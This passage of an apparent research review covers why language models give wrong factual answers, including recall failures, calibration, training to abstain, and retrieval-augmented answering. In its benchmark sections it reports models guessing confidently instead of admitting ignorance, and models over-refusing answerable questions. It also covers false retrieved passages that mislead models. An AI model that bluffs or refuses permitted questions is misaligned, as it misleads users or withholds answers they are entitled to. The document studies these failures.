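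These errors are too consistent to be noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the confident errors made under either of the two introductions occurred under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In one setting, Mistral-7B assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, while its instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth. A system that abstains only when the model is unsure would still give these answers.

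Simhi and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 27 billion weights. Their results show that a model's certainty is not a reliable test of whether it knows a fact, but the rates they measured may differ in stronger models.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

Some recall failures happen at the first token of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in a paper that shares its main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, with Ruscio and Thompson's study of copied activations. They wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. The main results exclude single-token answers, because the first token would give the model the whole answer.

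Supplying the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on three English tests. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it did not shrink as model size increased. A random token in the same place lowered every model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings of the answer combined.

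A model may also give a wrong answer when one of its likely first tokens would have started a correct one. This was the case for about 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, and the cue corrected 54% of those. In the other 57% of errors, none of the likely tokens matched the start of the reference answer. The cue still corrected 40% of these, whereas trying every likely token produced a correct answer for only 25%.

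However, the cue reveals part of the answer. A model that has stored only that the 1900 Olympics took place in a large European city could complete "P" as "Paris". Results in other languages show that the gains depend on how much the cue reveals. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest.

Sok and colleagues therefore built a control for the errors in which the correct start was not among the likely tokens. They paired questions of the same type, such as two about places, and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model assigned the two tokens about the same probability at the start of the answer. If the cue only narrowed the options, a model should continue "P" and "L" with equal confidence when the answer is Paris. The four models tested continued the correct start more confidently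 in 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. So the weights hold some information about many of these answers. But the preference is modest, and many of the corrected errors may still be guesses helped by the cue.

### Whether a correct answer proves that the model holds the fact

When a model answers correctly under some condition, all these studies infer that the fact was in its weights. A model can also be right because the prompt narrows the choice or because it makes many attempts. The studies guard against these explanations to different degrees.

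The encoding test often supplies a whole paragraph about the subject, and a strong model may guess well from that context. The main safeguard is the rule against guessable answers, but some can still get through. The instructions to Gemini-2.5-Pro rate "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a sentence that introduces someone as "a British professional", and a model could get that right fairly often without having heard of the player. Later checks threw out about two thirds of the candidate answers, which probably removed many easy cases. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, which limits how many answers a weak guesser could get from context alone. Stronger models guess better, so the 95% to 98% for the best models could still be somewhat too high. A version of the test with invented people would measure the effect of guessing directly.

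Repeated attempts are a greater problem for the re-asking test. Suppose a model lacks a fact and has an independent 5% chance of guessing it on each attempt. Over 30 rewordings, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, in which case the error would count as a semantic illusion. Under the majority rule of Calderon and colleagues, the same model would need at least five correct answers out of eight to a single prompt, and the chance of that is about 1 in 65,000. The majority rule protects much less against an educated guess that the model repeats every time, so the rule against guessable answers is also necessary.

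For the median question classed as a semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' data, Llama produced a correct answer on 13% of the paraphrases and Gemma on 17%, or about four or five out of 30. Either weak recall or repeated guessing among a few plausible candidates would produce these repeated correct answers.

The paraphrases did not, on average, make the correct answer more probable, so they probably contained no hints. The labels also changed little with more paraphrases, as those based on ten largely agreed with those based on 30. Kim and colleagues note that adding more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the facts that no rewording can reach. Lucky guesses can inflate the share of semantic illusions, because every extra attempt is another chance to guess correctly.

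The definition of knowing has the opposite weakness of being too strict, because a model that answers only three of the four questions correctly does not count as knowing the fact. By this standard, GPT-5 directly knows about 65% of the facts it encodes, compared with 83% if only the direct questions count. For 40% to 50% of the facts that count as not known, the larger models fail only the reversed questions. Combining the loosest standard for storage with the strictest one for access makes the gap between them as wide as possible. The gap remains under a more lenient standard, since GPT-5 still fails on 17% of the facts it encodes when the question follows the order of the text.

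A single badly written question can also make a known fact look inaccessible. Calderon and colleagues checked 237 facts by hand for which four strong models all failed the same question, and removed 43 of them. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up an even larger share of the errors. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 98.2% of the answers checked.

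Even so, all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training. For questions about an obscure company report or a local newspaper, many more errors may come from facts the model never learned.

### Why thinking helps some models more than others

Thinking could improve factual answers by making them more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right, by letting the model work the answer out from other facts, or by helping it recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues favour the last explanation.

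Models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, gave a higher share of correct answers to the same question when they used thinking. More variety would not explain this, because it would not make a model consistently right. Thinking also recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models had missed, but at most about 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. These results fit the explanation that thinking improves recall, but they are not conclusive, because a model that has never learned a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could have inferred it.

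Comparing types of question gives more direct evidence against inference as the explanation. Gekhman and colleagues, whose filler-text experiments showed that extra computation can aid recall, compared simple questions with ones that need several steps or some reasoning. They found no sign that thinking helped more on the complex questions, although only about a tenth of the 1,000 questions were complex.

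Reasoning affects small models differently. The Gemma 3 models have no special training in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. In the versions with 4 billion weights or more, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts but lowered the chance of being right nearly every time. Sok and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same family. When the models reasoned 16 times, at least one answer was correct about as often as when they were given the first token, but they did much worse when they reasoned once with greedy decoding. For these models, prompted reasoning seems to produce more candidate answers without making them give the right one reliably.

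This appears to conflict with another result from Gekhman and colleagues, who report that less capable models gain more from thinking. The weakest of the three models they tested was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and thinking nearly doubled the share of hard questions it answered correctly at least once in many attempts. But this model was trained to think, and the measure requires only one correct answer per question. Training therefore probably matters more than size, though Calderon and colleagues caution that the model families differ in too many ways to be sure.

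Small models also lack more facts. Gemma 3 12B appears in both large studies, and in the one by Calderon and colleagues, about half of the facts it could not produce even with thinking were encoding failures. For Gemini-3-Pro, the proportion was about one in eight. Many of the smaller model's confabulations may therefore involve facts it never stored, and the shares Kim and colleagues report should not be assumed to hold for the strongest systems.

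### Choosing a remedy

When a model lacks a fact, developers can train the next model on more data about the subject, or make that model larger so that it retains more. For a model already in use, retrieval is usually the practical choice, since fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. Retrieval can also fail, for example when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer.

For a recall failure, rewording the question is the easiest thing to try, but it leaves the user with several answers and no indication of which is right. If only four or five of 30 paraphrases produce the correct answer, a vote among the answers can easily select a wrong one. Sok and colleagues had the same problem when varying the first token. They had Llama-3.1 8B generate continuations from 36 different first characters and select the one it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds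 of the questions, but the gain was small because the model usually gave its own wrong start a higher score.

Thinking avoids this problem in models trained for it, because the single answer they give is more often correct. However, it takes extra computation on every question, and only 10% to 20% of the facts in the benchmark depend on it. To think only when necessary, a model would have to predict when direct recall will fail, and the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found suggest that it often could not. Invented facts in the reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy improves when only reasoning whose facts are all correct is kept. They checked those facts with a second model that could search the web, so this remedy relies on outside information.

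Further training can improve recall more permanently, as it probably did in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Calderon and colleagues also suggest adding questions and answers about each document to the pretraining data, so that the model is trained to use each fact in more than one form.

Retrieval can also correct a recall failure, and it is often the safest option when an error would have serious consequences. But assuming that a model needs retrieval is less suitable as a first diagnosis. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether asking the question differently would remove the errors.

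## Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can say that it doesn't know instead of stating a false one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The missing date is a gap in stored content, but giving three different dates despite the instruction is inference behaviour.

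### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.5. It gets 45 of the 60 right, which is 75%, and 20 of the 40, which is 50%. It is overconfident at 0.9 and well calibrated at 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

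ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.09

A calibrated model can still be ignorant. Suppose it is asked for the birthday of a person whose name did not appear in its training data. If it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it names will almost certainly be wrong. To avoid misleading the user, it must also abstain when its confidence is low.

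Researchers measure a model's confidence either from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which depend on the wording as well as the claim, or by asking the model to state a number, which is itself generated text. Either measure can disagree with the model's decision to answer or abstain. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models how confident they were after each reply and instructed them to report 0 if they had not given an answer. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 7% to 80% across models. Some Claude models often reported values such as 0.95 after abstaining, perhaps as their confidence in the decision to abstain.

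### Why training on true text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues consider a model that has only been pretrained, on text they assume contains no errors. They compare generating valid text with classifying a given text as valid or invalid. Any model that generates text can also classify it, by accepting as valid every text to which it gives a high enough probability. If the classification is hard, the model must therefore generate some errors.

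To make this precise, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The classification test draws half its examples from the training distribution and half at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous and err_c is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often training text passes the threshold and how often the model's own output does.

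The classifier can accept errors or reject valid texts, and the inequality follows from counting both kinds of mistake. Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together these errors make up a smaller share of E than of the model's output. For rejected valid texts, the count relies on training text falling below the threshold about as often as the model's output does, with a discrepancy of at most δ. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid texts each make up half the test.

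Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would lower the training penalty, so training would tend to make that adjustment.

The argument also assumes that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from what it reads about other people. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing used the same kind of count to estimate the chance of meeting something new. When 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

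The theorem subtracts corrections from that figure. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, these total about 2 percentage points plus δ, which is small for a well-calibrated model, so the lower bound is about 18%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, had earlier proved a version without prompts or abstentions. That earlier version does not depend on the network's architecture or the quality of the data.

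The minimum hallucination rate comes from missing content, but it applies only to models that imitate their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This program would be badly calibrated in their sense because it would abstain far more often than the text does. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a chatbot has to invent facts it doesn't know, such as birthdays.

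The general inequality also applies to errors that have little to do with missing facts. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The theory defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training text comes. A true statement that is absent from Wikipedia would therefore be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid texts from errors directly, but its main results assume training text without errors. Real training data contain falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate.

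### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that tests encourage the habit of guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give an abstention partial credit, though possibly less than it gives an answer that contains invented facts. The mathematics checker used to train Olmo 3 also scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

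They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and scoring answers accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model with a confidence of 0.6, the thresholds work out as follows:

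| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They want the prompt to state the threshold so that a single model can do well at every setting. If the penalty were hidden, a model would have no information about how cautious to be.

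The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the guessing seen in chatbots. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper. The scoring rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a 75% threshold and lose points.

### Calibration before and after later training

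Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same decline in models that write free answers. It compared three model families before and after the later stages of training, measuring confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The later versions were more overconfident in all three families. For Olmo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage, calibration was worse than in the base model after every later stage tested.

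Tan and colleagues then had each base model score the answers of its chatbot version. The table gives the ECE on two sets of factual questions. The last column is for the chatbot's own confidence, rescaled with a single temperature fitted on answers already marked right or wrong.

| Chatbot | Questions | Own confidence | Base model's confidence | Own confidence, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
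| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Rescaling the model's confidence with one fitted number removes most of the overconfidence, even though that number contains no information about any particular question. By the counterfactual definition, the overconfidence is therefore a failure of inference behaviour. Rescaling doesn't make the answers more accurate. The SQuAD results also show that base models can be badly calibrated, so later training is not the only cause.

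These results have several possible explanations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one, in which preference training teaches a model to concentrate its probability on the favoured answer and neglect others that might be correct. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

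Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can add to the problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3 on mathematics problems even before this training, and the training raised their confidence further. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B, a small model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. For the reasoning and factual tasks, the fine-tuning examples were the model's own correct answers.

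### Internal signals for unfamiliar names

A model can abstain selectively only if something in its activations differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Gemma 2, an open Google model. They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

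Next they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few directions chosen from a large set. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". Both directions separated known from unknown names across all four types of entity. The direction for unknown names was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

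Steering a model along these directions changes its answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer some without steering and nearly all when the researchers added the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to this direction. Adding the known-name direction had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

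Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned to decline questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The unknown-name direction also interfered with recall by reducing how much later parts of the network attended to the name when retrieving facts about it.

However, this signal concerns names more than individual facts. A model may recognize a politician's name without storing their birthdate. The labels also depend on the model's answers, so the model may store facts about some of the "unknown" entities but fail to recall them.

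### Whether ignorance leaves any trace in a model

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives cannot cure hallucination. On their account, a language model only continues text and has no means of withholding an answer. They argue that a low token probability reflects a rare pattern in the text rather than ignorance, and that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate". Rewards could teach a model to produce that phrase in certain contexts but not to recognize when it is true.

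Ferrando and colleagues found a signal inside the model that separates names it can answer questions about from names it can't. Changing this signal changed whether the model abstained, and they added random directions as a control. These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that models have no internal correlate of whether they know something. A model can also admit ignorance even though it must always produce tokens, because "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens.

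If the signal predicts whether the model can answer, training can connect it to abstention. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the signal tracks only how familiar a name is from text, which is still a statistical property, but familiarity can be useful without amounting to self-knowledge.

Their evidence comes from an external checker that compares a model's answers with a structured database and blocks any that the database doesn't support. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. These tests show that a reliable database can prevent errors on the subjects it covers, but they don't test whether the model has a signal of its own. They also report that models still gave false answers after prompting or fine-tuning to encourage abstention. An imperfect signal would explain this as well as the lack of one.

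They are right that an internal signal can't guarantee the truth, as the confident errors in the experiments of Simhi and colleagues show.

### Training a model to abstain

Kim and colleagues found that inviting a model to say "I don't know" is enough to stop some of its guessing. To make abstention last, developers can penalise errors during training. *TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 0.5.

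The method has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. Suppose that out of eight attempts, six are wrong, one is right and one is "I don't know". The average is −0.625, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If six attempts are right and one is wrong, the average is 0.625 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. With ordinary grading, "I don't know" never scores better than a wrong answer.

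A penalty of 1 sets the same confidence threshold for every use, although a medical service may need more caution than a trivia game. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models for explicit confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, and reports that the models largely keep their general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

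Another approach bases the reward for abstaining on evidence about each question. *CalibraRL* (2026), which works with retrieved documents, uses the model's other attempts at a question to estimate the probability that its accuracy on that question is below a chosen level. The reward for abstaining rises with that probability. Together with a reward for accurate confidence, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 30.8% across two models and three datasets.

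Training can also reward accurate stated confidence without requiring abstention. The penalty can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 0.6, 0.33 if it states 0.9 and 0.40 if it claims certainty, so it does best by stating its true accuracy. The training signal has to be strong enough. *CALIBER* (2026) asks models for their confidence both before and after reasoning, and reports that with a weak signal, the earlier estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

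Fine-tuning can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. One possible reason is that example answers stating facts the model doesn't hold may teach it to make specific claims without support. The model could also have lost facts it already held, as the small models of Zucchet and colleagues lost facts about earlier people when they trained on new ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the errors concern facts that the model previously held.

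### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and doesn't penalize abstention. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

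Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, on an older set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 knew more than its predecessor but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out. The table shows what the results would have been with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75. The older and newer question sets differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered or partial (%) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
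|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |

With the higher penalty, both older models would have scored lower than a model that abstained on every question. They might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to do so.

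Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, defined as the share of wrong answers among replies that are not correct. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. On the older questions, OpenAI reduced its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate is a poor measure of knowledge, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. For example, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

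Şenol and colleagues tested guessing more directly, with 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. The questions are split equally among four types: invented people, places or works; events after the model's training data ended; obscure facts; and values deleted from a document in the prompt. With reasoning off, the share of unqualified false answers ranged from 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 65% for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was nearly as high, at 63%.

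When a value was deleted, the models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases. When Şenol and colleagues restored it, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time, so they were not refusing everything. There was no such check on whether the models' caution was selective for the invented names or the obscure facts.

Şenol and colleagues combine restraint, avoidance of false answers and calibration into an Epistemic Honesty Quotient. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. A model can do well on one part and poorly on another. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the most restraint, but its calibration was middling when it answered. GPT-5.4-mini rarely held back, yet its calibration was the second best of the 14 models.

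The exact scores are less reliable than the broad ranking because a program labelled the replies. In a sample of 560 replies that people also labelled, the program underestimated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and its errors differed between model families. The same four Claude models still ranked highest under the human labels.

Better abstention can reduce false answers, but it can't supply missing facts. If Claude Fable 5.2 replaced every wrong answer on the Artificial Analysis test with "I don't know", its score would rise from 67 to 79, but the user would still not get a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions.

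## Supplying facts at answer time

Retrieval can supply the facts that abstention leaves missing, by putting a text that contains them into the prompt.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a small town opened. The system turns the question into a search query and scores the passages in a collection such as a company's files or the web by how well they match it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses a typical set-up with two scores. One counts the words that the query and the passage share and gives rare words more weight. The other compares embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, so a passage about the bridge's "inauguration" can match a query about its opening. The system averages the scores, puts the five best passages in the prompt with the question, and instructs the model to answer from them. In chatbots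 with built-in web search, the model itself decides whether to search and writes the query.

The argument for retrieval has three premises: the weights lack the fact, the search finds a passage containing it, and the model bases its answer on that passage. If all three hold and the passage is accurate, the answer should be right. But any of these premises can fail. The outside-knowledge methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected only about 20% of confabulations.

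### Accuracy with and without search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured how much built-in search helps models answer short questions, in tests run in August 2026. One set of 783 questions covers facts that predate the end of the models' training data. Another set of 288 covers facts that have changed since, such as who currently runs a company, so the models could not answer these correctly from their weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

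| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Changed facts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |

Search helped every model on the older facts, and it helped the two smaller models most. Even the best model failed on more than a quarter of the questions about changed facts. Other short questions are much easier to look up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores on its questions when models can use tools.

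Long answers contain many claims, so tests usually measure the share that are false. On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, browsing cut that share from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, and from 37.7% to 5.1% for the older o4-mini. The rates with browsing come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, and the rates without it come from a companion OpenAI chart. In real ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled, a higher share of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, 4.5% according to OpenAI, though the model may not have searched every time.

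*HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, in which an early error can affect later replies. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and still in about 30% with it.

### When the model already has the fact

Retrieval can make a model less accurate if its weights already hold the answer. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model that had to answer only from retrieved passages was about six percentage points less accurate than the same model with no passages. Without passages, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as a team that the American football player Colin Kaepernick had played for, but when the search failed to find the answer, it replied "Not enough information". It also abstained in all 147 runs in which it received three true passages on unrelated subjects.

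The model was following its instructions. A prompt that allowed it to fall back on its own knowledge might have avoided the loss, but could also have led to more guesses. Even without a strict instruction, extra text can interfere with recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which six models did not use facts they had learned in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained a passage, relevant or not.

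### When the search misses

Kale sorted the errors that remained after a search into three types. On the older facts, 50% to 60% of each model's errors came from a poor query, 23% to 40% from an outdated or inadequate source, and only 11% to 17% from misreading the right information after finding it. However, the answers were usually a couple of words long, which makes them easy to copy from a text.

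A simple outside pipeline did much better than built-in search on the changed facts. It ran a Google search, then had the model summarize the top two results and answer from the summary. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%, depending on the model. The two systems used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. It does show that the models could use good evidence when they received it.

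Questions with several steps need several facts. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a system must find the director's name and the birthplace. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes such questions in its search test because a model is less likely to have stored every fact they require. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measured what share of the steps in scientific questions appeared in the retrieved text or the model's partial answers. Among answers with little supporting evidence, accuracy was 30.6% when fewer than 80% of the steps appeared and 66.7% when more did. Some of that gap may exist because evidence for easier questions is also easier to find.

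### When the passages lack the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated search failures from failures to use the search results. They define context as sufficient if the retrieved passages support a plausible and definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

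Even standard tests often supply too little information to answer their questions. Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, had insufficient context.

They also found that passages made three leading models of 2024 abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval supplies information that lets a model answer more questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

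Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they used information stored in their weights, and sometimes the answer was easy to guess, as with a yes-or-no question.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested other defects in the context. It took questions that leading models had answered correctly and altered the question or the text, for example by deleting a name or adding a contradictory figure. The best of the more than 30 models tested correctly refused 73.0% of the defective questions with one document and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so these figures understate how often models refused. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals in the single-document test, but it also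 refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

In many real cases, the supplied passages answer a question only partly. *CLADE* (2026) tests whether passages that give only a broader category lead models to guess the specific answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) uses questions that the passages cover only in part, so the model should answer the covered parts and abstain on the rest.

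A false passage can get past a check for missing information. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but an average of 41.6% when one passage contained a plausible false answer, and 63% of those replies repeated the false answer. Such a passage counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

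Setiawan then compared each answer with the one the model gave without passages, and had the system abstain if they conflicted. This cut the answer rate on false passages to 13.3%, but also discarded about half of the answers the models had got right from accurate passages.

### When a text contradicts a stored belief

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on questions where either the model's original answer or a supplied document was wrong. GPT-4o followed the document 90% of the time when only the document was right. When only its original answer was right, it still adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Models were less likely to follow a document if they had been confident in their own answer or if the document's claim was implausible. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose correct maximum was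 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document stated that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document stated 300 mg.

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, each with one false sentence as the context. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a further test of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the false sentence. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

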